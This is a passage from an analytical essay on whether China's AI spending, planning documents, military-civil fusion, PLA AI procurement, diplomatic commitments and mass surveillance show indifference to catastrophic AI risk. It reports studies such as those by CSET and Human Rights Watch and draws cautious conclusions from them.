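Acharya and Arnold attached "very low certainty" to the total and asked readers to treat the figures only as orders of magnitude. The calls for proposals date from late 2018 and 2019 and are only a proxy for 2018 spending, and the military figure is close to a guess. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The finance ministry's figures support them, since the R&D spending it itemised for 2018 totalled $63.3 billion across all fields. Spending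 $70 billion on AI research alone would have exceeded that total. The CSET range was about the same as what the US government planned to spend on AI research in 2020.

Some large figures are still plausible after the correction. Wang's figure of $14.75 billion for Chinese government spending in 2023 is above the CSET range, but spending would have reached it by growing 12% a year from the top of that range.

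### Money announced, raised and invested

Many of the largest Chinese funding figures come from government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries. A ministry, province or city pledges some capital and invites venture capital firms, state-owned companies and other investors to add much more. The fund then buys shares in companies. Suppose a city pledges 1 billion yuan and announces a fund of 5 billion. A foreign newspaper may report the 5 billion, but if outside investors contribute only 1 billion, the fund has 2 billion. If it invests that over ten years, companies receive about 200 million yuan a year.

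Nationally, government guidance funds also fell short of their targets. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, counted 1,849 funds by 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). Only 26% of the funds had reached their target size, and only about a third had made any investment. CSET had earlier found that the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a planned 11 trillion by the start of 2020.

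For AI, actual spending fell even further below the announced sums. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technology, with targets totalling $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised at most a third of their targets. If these 48 had raised a third, they held about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, which would have been unusually fast, they invested about $40 billion in 2018. Most of the funds also backed chips, new materials and other things, so Acharya and Arnold put the AI share at $2 billion to $8 billion. Even the upper figure is little more than 1% of the announced sum. The money bought shares in businesses, so only part of it would have paid for research.

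Wei and colleagues blame the shortfall on a shortage of good private partners and of good companies to invest in, turnover among local leaders, and the difficulty of judging how well a fund performs. Acharya and Arnold add that fund managers gain little when a risky investment succeeds, so they prefer established companies and industrial parks. But some funds have done very well. The national semiconductor fund raised 138.72 billion yuan against a target of 120 billion and earned a 125% return in five years.

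In January 2025 that fund's third phase became the main backer of a new national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The sum is substantial, but it comes to about 6 billion yuan a year if the fund invests it over ten years.

State support also includes bank loans and power subsidies, which counts of grants and funds miss. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), reports that Chinese banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan to small and medium technology firms by the end of 2025, and that some large banks were aiming for growth of about 30% in loans to innovative companies. In the same collection, Charles Sun of Yale describes power subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The CSET figures are therefore a poor guide to the scale of Chinese support today. This support shows how much the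 government wants an AI industry. But leaders who thought AI could cause a catastrophe and expected to manage the danger would be about as likely to provide it as leaders who were indifferent to the danger, so even an accurate $70 billion figure would have been weak evidence of their beliefs.

### Spreading AI, or building a superhuman one?

The purpose of the state's AI spending matters more to catastrophic risk than the amount. A government trying to build AI smarter than people has to confront the risk of losing control of it sooner than one that wants better factories.

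The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 focuses on using AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025, translated by CSET). The document never mentions general AI. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it expects a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It does not explain what the 70% is a percentage of. Since smart devices include AI-enabled phones, officials could come close to the target without much change in how people work.

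The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, does mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). One sentence in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The planners also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" and feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, the sort of equipment a laboratory pursuing AGI would need. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and found the language of competition and acceleration strikingly close to that of the American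 AI Action Plan. A columnist in the South China Morning Post saw hints of AGI ambitions even in AI Plus, because it emphasizes models' basic capabilities.

Johanna Costigan, who edited the forum with Graham Webster, concludes that Beijing treats AGI as a worthwhile subject for researchers and has not staked the future on it. The case for this view is stronger. General AI gets a few words in the Five-Year Plan's 62 chapters, while AI Plus has its own box with entries for each of its six fields. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI. The plan's Chinese term, 通用人工智能, also leans towards "general-purpose", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind like a person's. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, likewise expected the planners to bet on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces.

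The plan's table of headline targets supports the same conclusion. None of its 20 indicators, some binding and the rest only "anticipatory", is about AI itself. The closest is an anticipatory target to raise core digital industries' share of the economy from 10.5% to 12.5%. The binding targets cover schooling, pollution, carbon, forests, grain and energy. Under "security and safeguards", the planners listed grain and energy capacity but nothing on the safety of technology.

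Chinese planners seem to think of AI mainly as a technology to deploy. This fits the milder form of disbelief, in which leaders have never given loss of control much thought. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country that uses AI agents in 90% of any area will depend heavily on how those agents behave. A Chinese company could also build a superhuman system without planners telling it to. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI.

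### Every province wants a data centre

Provincial leaders treat national targets as orders. Wei and colleagues describe a campaign style of government in which every province and major city set up guidance funds, whether or not it had companies worth backing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments also raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone would use them. The resulting small, scattered sites compete for a limited supply of AI chips.

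Chinese leaders have complained about this too. In July 2025 Xi asked a conference on urban policy whether every province in the country needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The Five-Year Plan instructs officials to build computing infrastructure in an "orderly" way, which Schaefer reads as the central government taking back control over where it is built. In a passage on industry in general, the planners promise to monitor production capacity and deal with "vicious competition".

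A leadership that put growth above everything else would have had less reason to object to overbuilding. But Xi was complaining about waste, and he could have made the same complaint about any industry. The episode is more relevant to the possibility that leaders care about AI risk but fail to restrain others. Chinese companies may be unable to refuse the Party, as Remler argued, but central instructions can fail even when nobody refuses them. Local officials carried out one instruction so eagerly that they got in the way of another. A safety rule could fail in the same way if it slowed down a province's favourite AI company.

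### Danger in the 2017 plan

The opening part of the 2017 plan lists changes to employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations as risks of AI. Under the plan, China should develop AI vigorously while attaching "great importance to the potential safety risks and challenges" and keeping the technology safe, reliable and controllable. Each of the plan's three steps also includes rules and ethical norms, as the table above shows.

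The detail comes in a later part on "guarantee measures". There the drafters proposed:

- research on civil and criminal liability, with a system for tracing who is responsible when AI does harm;
- a code of conduct for the people who design AI products, and plans for emergencies in complex situations;
- supervision of the whole process, from the design of an algorithm to the use of the product;
- evaluation of AI systems for complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability, which means how far people can understand why a system did what it did;
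- standard testing methods, a shared test platform and an early-warning mechanism.

The drafters came closest to describing loss of control when they called for China to study "robot alienation and safety supervision" as problems common to all countries. The Chinese word for "alienation" (异化) is also used for Marx's idea that something people have made can turn into a power over them. The drafters did not define the term further, so it could refer to machines that slip out of human control or to a vaguer worry about what robots will do to society.

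These passages look routine for several reasons. "Safe, reliable and controllable" is a stock phrase, and Sheehan found that leaders often used it to mean freedom from foreign suppliers. The heading of the section on law presents law as a way to "promote the development of AI", and the section's rules for self-driving cars and service robots are meant to prepare for rapid use. The plan named no agency to run the supervision system and gave it no money. An office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose main job was to advance the technology, was responsible for carrying out the plan. Even in the section on supervision, the stated priorities were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, neither of which covers a mass-casualty accident.

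However, the list includes interpretability and supervision at the design stage, which is more detail than the plan needed merely to sound responsible. The promises also led to regulation. By 2025, the plan's target date for the first AI laws, the Cyberspace Administration's rules and assessments were in force. These dealt mainly with political content, and only the safety frameworks issued from 2024 addressed more extreme dangers. The plan's safety passages were a serious programme for regulating AI as an ordinary technology. Their only possible reference to catastrophe was one ambiguous phrase, which is weak evidence that someone involved in the drafting had thought about it.

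Leaders who had never considered an AI catastrophe would probably have produced much the same text as leaders who had considered one and thought it remote. In 2017 language models could barely write a coherent page, so the view that catastrophe was remote was common in every country. The passages do count against the cruder claim that Chinese planners wanted AI so badly that they gave no thought to what might go wrong.

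Later plans repeat many of the same promises. In AI Plus, the State Council calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and adds newer worries about opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. The Five-Year Plan includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response in a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system", and lists interpretability among the algorithms that researchers should study. The government first promised an early-warning mechanism in 2017 and was still promising to strengthen it in 2026, which may reflect a lasting commitment or an unfinished job. Both later documents also promote open-source AI, and the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Chorzempa points out that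 the American plan also favours open models, despite the same risk.

The Five-Year Plan's chapter on new industries proposes exploring "trigger-based regulation". This may be the plan's most revealing safety provision, though it does not mention AI catastrophe. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear, often after the problems have become highly visible. She writes that China's internet economy grew up under this kind of tolerance and that regulators now treat generative AI similarly. This method suits dangers that first appear as small accidents, but it would do little against a system whose first serious failure was also very large, unless the promised early-warning system alerted regulators beforehand.

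## How far did military-civil fusion go, and does it show recklessness with military AI?

Waiting for small accidents before writing rules is hardest to defend with weapons, because the first serious failure of a military AI system could start a war. Critics who thought China careless about such dangers often pointed to military-civil fusion (军民融合), the policy of joining civilian and military technology. Some American officials took it to mean that every Chinese company serves the army on command. Even if they were right, that would not by itself show recklessness, since a country could merge its civilian and military industries completely and still test every weapon carefully.

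### From Deng's arms factories to Xi's commission

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced the policy's forerunner, "civil-military integration" (军民结合), which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce goods for the civilian economy. President Hu Jintao called for "fusion" in 2007, but few people in the United States paid attention, as Tobin, Goldman and Kurata recall in *Beyond Fusion* (2024). Under Xi Jinping the main aim has instead been to let the military draw on civilian technology and to make the state-owned arms makers face competition, according to a study of Chinese military contracts by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*.

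Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in 2014 and took charge of a new Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development in 2017, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The PRC’s “Military-Civil Fusion” Strategy Is a Global Security Threat* by Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state. The Party also wrote the strategy into its constitution in October 2017. In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), American researchers Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai read this high-level attention as a sign of weakness. State-owned companies had dominated Chinese defence for 30 years, cut off from the country's most inventive firms, and earlier reforms had stalled.

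Technology reaches the military by several routes, of which procurement is the most visible. Since 2015 the PLA has put more of its tenders on public websites, where companies can compete for them, although many military projects still require special licences and secrecy clearances. A small first contract can lead to invitations to bid on unpublished tenders, often with better margins than civilian work. Several hundred universities take military money, teach military students or do defence research. Investment funds also buy shares in useful companies. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 such funds, with expected capital of $68.5 billion, though some seemed to claim more money than they had raised. Companies also work directly with arms makers. Baidu, the search company, reportedly had a joint laboratory on AI for command and control with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation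 (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics.

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but the goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. One plausible reason is that the phrase became a liability for Chinese companies once the US government started designing sanctions around it. The national legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had made little further progress by 2020.

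### How Washington described it

The U.S. State Department's one-page summary, *What is Military-Civil Fusion?*, called fusion an "aggressive, national strategy" to give China the world's most technologically advanced military. It said the Party was pursuing this strategy through its own research and by acquiring foreign technology, "including through theft". It also said the Party expected AI to drive the next revolution in warfare and wanted to be the first to achieve "intelligent warfare". Ford went further and wrote that the policy had the full force of law, so nobody within Beijing's reach could refuse to comply.

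Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both said that Chinese law forces companies to share technology with the military. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that a recent amendment to China's constitution required researchers to share everything with the PLA. Some specialists described military-civil fusion more broadly. Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, told a congressional commission that it was a "holistic approach to national development". She also treated its implications for the United States as serious (Weinstein, 2021).

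Several American measures rested partly on the official description of military-civil fusion. In April 2020 the Commerce Department widened its definition of a "military end user", which made more Chinese buyers subject to export controls, as The Diplomat's *US Targets China's Quest for Military-Civil Fusion* (2020) reported. The next month President Trump ordered officials to deny or cancel visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in the strategy. His administration also cited fusion when it tried to ban TikTok, and officials cited it in arguing to exclude Huawei from American networks. The approach continued after that administration, and by mid-2026 the Pentagon had put Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Asia Times.

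The American complaint was mainly about theft, military ambition and coercion. Even if all the charges were accurate, we would learn little from them about whether Chinese commanders worry that an AI system might malfunction. The State Department's summary doesn't mention the subject.

### Does every Chinese company serve the army?

Kania and Laskai thought American policymakers were treating military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact when it was still an aspiration. They corrected four beliefs: that Xi invented the policy, that it already gives China a clear advantage over the United States, that the law requires companies to take part, and that nearly all of them do.

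In his legal claim, Thiel seems to have confused the national constitution with the Party's own, which binds only Party members. The Party constitution lists fusion among seven strategies for members to carry out, alongside reviving the countryside and sustainable development. Some Chinese laws do impose vague duties. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and companies to safeguard national security, and the intelligence law that Remler cites requires help with intelligence work. But Kania and Laskai found no statute that compels companies to join in fusion, and Chinese experts complained that the policy lacked a proper legal basis.

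The lack of a law requiring companies to share technology would not protect a company if the army badly wanted what it had. Kania and Laskai accept that officials could force a company to hand over its technology. But they argue that force works poorly in general, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot coerce that many firms into inventing things together. So the state mostly offers money and contracts.

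Companies have also resisted the state in other matters. When the internet regulator asked Didi for user data, the ride-hailing company hesitated and then supplied it on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. These cases weaken Remler's picture of companies with no room to refuse the Party and make it more plausible that leaders could want a safety rule and fail to get it. However, they mostly predate the crackdown on technology companies, in which regulators humbled Alibaba and investigated Didi. Such resistance would take more nerve after that.

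Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. Foreign investment disqualified a firm from the necessary licences, which was a further obstacle for some of the best-known companies. Qihoo 360, whose founder used the development-first slogan to argue against a pause in AI, gave up its American stock market listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

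Chinese strategists regarded the United States as having the most complete military-civil fusion of any country, and they copied American research competitions and the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Because the policy was modelled on American practice, it is weak evidence that China was unusually indifferent to danger.

In Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), Kania and Laskai still call the concerns about fusion legitimate and note that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the same congressional commission that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to catch up with and surpass the United States, and could matter most in new fields such as AI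 and robotics. The 2% figure can also understate the policy's military value, since a few excellent drone makers could matter more to an army than thousands of firms that write accounting software.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts?

McFaul and colleagues at CSET measured participation using 2,857 public PLA notices of contracts for AI-related goods and services awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts covered drones, language and vision models, data systems and simulators, among other things. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won contracts. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more and sorted them into three groups.

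| Kind of organisation | Prominent examples | Disclosed value of contracts | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | CETC; makers of missiles, ships and aircraft | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | iFlytek Digital (speech and language); PIESAT (satellite data) | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | Chinese Academy of Sciences; the "Seven Sons" | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

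All of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with long-standing military ties, won contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the most successful of them, won 33, including one worth about $167,000 for a decision system that combines people and machines. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 and CETC won 90. Eleven of the 15 most successful organisations were state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions.

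Companies that report no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners, or 72%, and they won 764 contracts, more than either other group. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. These newcomers win many small contracts, but the old arms makers still get most of the money, about 63% of the disclosed value of repeat winners' contracts. Some newcomers are less independent than they appear. iFlytek Digital, the most successful, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group of iFlytek executives took over its shares.

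McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition, because all three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid for. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the rates cover only organisations that had already won at least twice and the notices name only the three most competitive bidders. The rates therefore leave out most unsuccessful newcomers. A private company bidding for the first time may be much less likely to win than a state-owned one.

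The evidence against the idea that companies must serve the PLA on command is stronger. If the PLA could order any company to work for it, it would have little reason to advertise small contracts, let thousands of organisations compete for them, or punish companies that cheat to win them. In February 2026, a PLA notice revealed a one-year ban on a 266-person IT company from China's coal belt for submitting falsified bidding documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

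The sums are small compared with China's total military spending, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that listed a value total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each on average. The true amount is certainly higher because secret contracts are missing. Between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, the number of notices grew by 20% and their value by 12.5%. By 2024, then, military-civil fusion in AI was real and widening, and the traditional arms industry still led it.

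### What the PLA asks for

Award notices show who gets paid but give few details of the work. Those details appear in requests for proposals, where the PLA describes what it wants companies to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests from the same two years, concentrating on systems for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. It finds the PLA experimenting in every domain of war.

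Many requests are for decision support systems, which gather information and recommend actions to commanders. At the highest level, the PLA wanted software to collect news, social media and business data from around the world and predict unrest, political tension and the course of major events. At lower levels, it wanted tools to recognise camouflaged soldiers, track ships and submarines, and work out the orbits of satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for a library of material for making deepfakes in at least ten languages, and for models to detect deepfakes. The PLA also asked for a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of another outbreak like Covid, so its planners think about some catastrophes.

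Many of the contracts allow only three to six months from signing to completion, which could suggest recklessness. Such a short deadline would be alarming for a missile-launch system, but Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They think the small budgets point to prototypes that the PLA expects will often fail. A cautious army also has reason to build cheap prototypes, because it can learn what goes wrong before it depends on a system. Many requests exclude companies less than three years old, which an army that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do.

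The other feature, more troubling than the deadlines, is the PLA's reason for wanting machine advice. Its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues believe they hope decision support will compensate. A human check works only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong, and officers whose superiors doubt their judgement may be poorly placed to overrule it. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a system might read an American warning as preparation for an attack, and an inexperienced commander might accept that reading because he has no better one. Probasco and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that American diplomats may have to rethink how they signal to China.

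Many other armed forces want the same tools. The American, Israeli and Ukrainian militaries already use AI to support decisions, and American forces have used commercial AI in war. The requests are good evidence of the PLA's ambition, but they don't show which systems worked, what tests they had to pass, or whether any entered service, so they are much weaker evidence of how the PLA treats a system that fails.

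### What Chinese defence experts fear

Chinese military writers discuss failure openly, though usually in Chinese and for one another. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and staff of arms companies and their research institutes wrote 16. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or other parts of the government.

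Their first complaint is about data. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has few combat records for training AI systems. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and authors from a naval academy noted that some military data exists only on paper. A system trained on such data may fail when battlefield conditions differ from it. An enemy can make this worse by corrupting the training data or designing inputs that cause a model to make errors.

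Testing could catch some of these faults, but the authors think China's tests are inadequate because costs are high, standards are missing, and an autonomous weapon can't be tried in every situation it might face. Several want every part tested both alone and within the larger system, since a drone that behaves well by itself may not do so in a swarm.

Most of the authors Bresnick cites fear that AI and other new technologies could upset the balance between major powers, by encouraging pre-emptive strikes, feeding arms races and making escalation harder to control. Some describe how it might happen. If nobody can explain why an early-warning algorithm has reported an attack, leaders must decide whether to believe it with almost no time to check. Intruders could tamper with the computers that control nuclear weapons, and a victim unable to tell how far they had got might assume the worst.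 Bresnick has summarised the fear as one of "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war, in an article excerpted in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*

A few of these writers come close to describing loss of control as AI safety researchers mean it. One warns that humans may not be able to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society, and others want limits on military use for that reason. More often, the writers use "controllability" to discuss narrower problems, such as a weapon hitting the wrong target, a hacker taking over a drone, or a crisis moving faster than commanders can follow. Any of these could kill many people even if no AI system pursued goals of its own.

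Bresnick's sample probably overstates how common such worries are. He chose the 59 articles because they discuss problems, and his search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", which would bring up authors who think about escalation. He also doesn't claim that the authors influence policy. Their worry is also partly practical, since unreliable weapons lose battles and an officer could demand better testing just to win.

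Even so, the articles are hard to reconcile with an army that dismisses the danger. Their authors wrote for colleagues in official journals, in a country where criticising the military can damage a career, so they had little reason to invent a fear of uncontrolled escalation to please foreigners. Yet they generally want China to build these weapons, because they see AI as its best chance of overtaking the American military, which they believe is still ahead. At least one explicitly urges caution in using military AI, but the general view seems to be that the danger is real and military strength matters more.

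### What China has promised

China's diplomats described something like loss of control years before these articles appeared. In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Their position paper defined such weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn and extend its abilities beyond human expectations. The definition shows that Chinese officials had considered a machine that escapes its operators' control. It also meant the ban would restrict armies very little, because few would want a weapon with all five features, and any weapon with an off switch would remain legal.

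China's record since then is mixed.

| Date | Forum | Proposal | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Summit on military AI, The Hague | Non-binding call for responsible use | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly | Resolution seeking a UN report on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Summit on military AI, Seoul | Non-binding "blueprint", including human control in nuclear decisions | Did not endorse |
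| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Summit on military AI, A Coruña | Non-binding principles | Did not sign; nor did the United States |

The Lima statement is the most important of these for catastrophic risk. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, but China had not.

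However, he gave up little by making the promise. A leader who insists on the Party's absolute command of the army would not want a machine to launch its missiles, whether or not he worried about AI in general. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to check that the promise is being kept. The statement also covers less than the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months before. In Seoul, governments called for human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision, while the two presidents in Lima mentioned only the decision itself. The Lima wording therefore allows a leader to rely on an algorithm to detect incoming missiles, even though a false alarm from it could be as deadly as letting a machine launch on its own.

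Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The Chinese account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted the following month. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it covers much more than nuclear weapons, but the Chinese government has not published the same commitment, and the claim rests on one American official's account of a private conversation.

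### Promises and purchases

Chinese purchases do not contradict these promises, because the promises are so broad. The PLA can buy thousands of targeting and decision tools and still have a human make the final decision. An officer is "involved" whether they spend a few seconds approving a list of targets or an hour questioning it. The difference matters for safety, and neither the public contracts nor the diplomatic statements show which kind of involvement the PLA intends.

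Almost any large military that thought AI might decide its next war would probably have made purchases like these. The 9,000 requests all come from the same drive to modernise the PLA with AI, so they cannot count as separate pieces of evidence. An army indifferent to accidents would have issued them, but so, probably, would one that feared accidents but feared defeat more. A commentary in China-US Focus explains this second motive. According to the commentary, China and the United States lack trust and good communication, so each fears falling behind and speeds up its military investment. Only leaders frightened enough of military AI to be ready to give it up would have behaved very differently, and China's procurement is strong evidence that its leaders were not that frightened.

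The expert articles are evidence against the idea that China's military simply didn't believe in the risks, although the specialists who wrote them may have no say over what the PLA buys. The strongest argument for recklessness combines these articles with the PLA's requests to companies. By 2022 Chinese specialists had warned that military AI was hard to explain and poorly tested, and that its users were likely to trust it too much. In the next two years the PLA asked companies for systems to advise officers whose judgement it doubted. If commanders put those systems into service before fixing the faults, they were taking a serious risk that their own experts had described. But the same requests would be part of a careful programme if the prototypes stayed in the laboratory until they passed demanding tests.

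## Does mass surveillance show indifference to AI danger?

Chinese police have used AI on the population for years, so we know more about how the police treat faulty systems than about how the army does. We also know a great deal about the harm this has caused, which Western writers have often treated as a sign of how China would handle AI in general. The Associated Press report on the May 2023 meeting where Xi and other officials warned of AI's risks also described the electronic monitoring and detention of Uyghurs, and quoted Drexel and Kelley on China's "blithe attitude toward technological risk".

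### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region in northwest China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live, run a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. A subsidiary of the military electronics company CETC supplied it. The Human Rights Watch report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, describes the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it.

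The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials' visits to people's homes. Officials enter details such as a person's blood type, height and car colour. When someone departs from what the system counts as normal, it sends an officer an instruction to investigate. Using too much electricity, carrying a phone registered to somebody else, or leaving one's home district without permission can trigger an instruction. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention and 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. Some of the people it flagged went to political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) concluded from a leaked list of detainees that the program arbitrarily selected Turkic Muslims for possible detention.

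Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". The researchers could not log in or reach the central servers, so the system may do more than the app shows. But Chinese authorities claimed at the time that sophisticated technology let them target terrorists precisely. The gap between that claim and the code is more relevant to AI danger than the cruelty. Officials acted on a crude system's output across a whole region, and no independent court or newspaper could expose its mistakes. This is evidence that they tolerate errors when the victims cannot complain.

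### Cameras across the country

The Ministry of Public Security ran the earlier national camera programmes, Skynet and Safe Cities. In 2015 nine Party and state bodies issued the policy for a later programme, Sharp Eyes, which extended the network into the countryside and was meant to cover every key public space by the end of 2020. Estimates of how many cameras China has vary widely. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) cites analysts who estimate that China has more than half of the world's nearly one billion cameras, while Chik's *China big brother watching everywhere not quite yet report says* puts the number at 200 million or more.

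Procurement records show more clearly what officials wanted. ChinaFile, a US-based online magazine, analysed about 76,000 government notices on surveillance technology from 2004 to May 2020. Authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, the number of notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, and Sharp Eyes projects cost more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) over five years.

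The same records show that the state could not see everything. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and many officials were trying to buy software to connect incompatible local systems. ChinaFile also warns that a notice shows what officials hoped to do, not necessarily what they installed or how well it worked.

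Since 2025 the police have been adding language models, which can search and summarise the data that cameras collect. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Hangzhou had connected DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city, and that many local police bureaus had announced similar projects. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners and predict their behaviour. Ryan and colleagues judged that such uses were still at an early stage. By 2026 local authorities were fitting millions of old cameras with vision and language models, partly to predict unrest, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

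### The missing social credit score

China has no national "social credit score" that AI calculates for every citizen from their purchases, friends and opinions, though many Western accounts of Chinese surveillance describe one. The State Council published a plan for a social credit system in 2014, but the result was a loose collection of records and blacklists, much of it about whether companies pay their debts and obey regulations. The best-known blacklist, run by the Supreme People's Court, stops people who have ignored court judgments, usually by failing to pay what they owe, from buying plane tickets and seats on high-speed trains.

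Two other scoring systems, neither of them a national score, helped create the confusion. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong province, tried scoring residents on their conduct, with mostly minor rewards and penalties. Ant Group also ran Sesame Credit, a commercial rating that customers could use to avoid paying deposits.

The blacklists can be harsh and unfair, but they need little or no AI. Police plans come closest to the popular image. ChinaFile found that two counties in Gansu wanted a camera system to give everyone it recorded a daily risk score, based partly on whether they were entering an area for the first time.

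### What police buy after a protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues tested whether Chinese officials buy AI for political control, and whether those purchases help the AI industry. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and counted the software those companies registered with the government. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

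Their basic model compares each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time:

$$\text{AI}_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{Unrest}_{i,t} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

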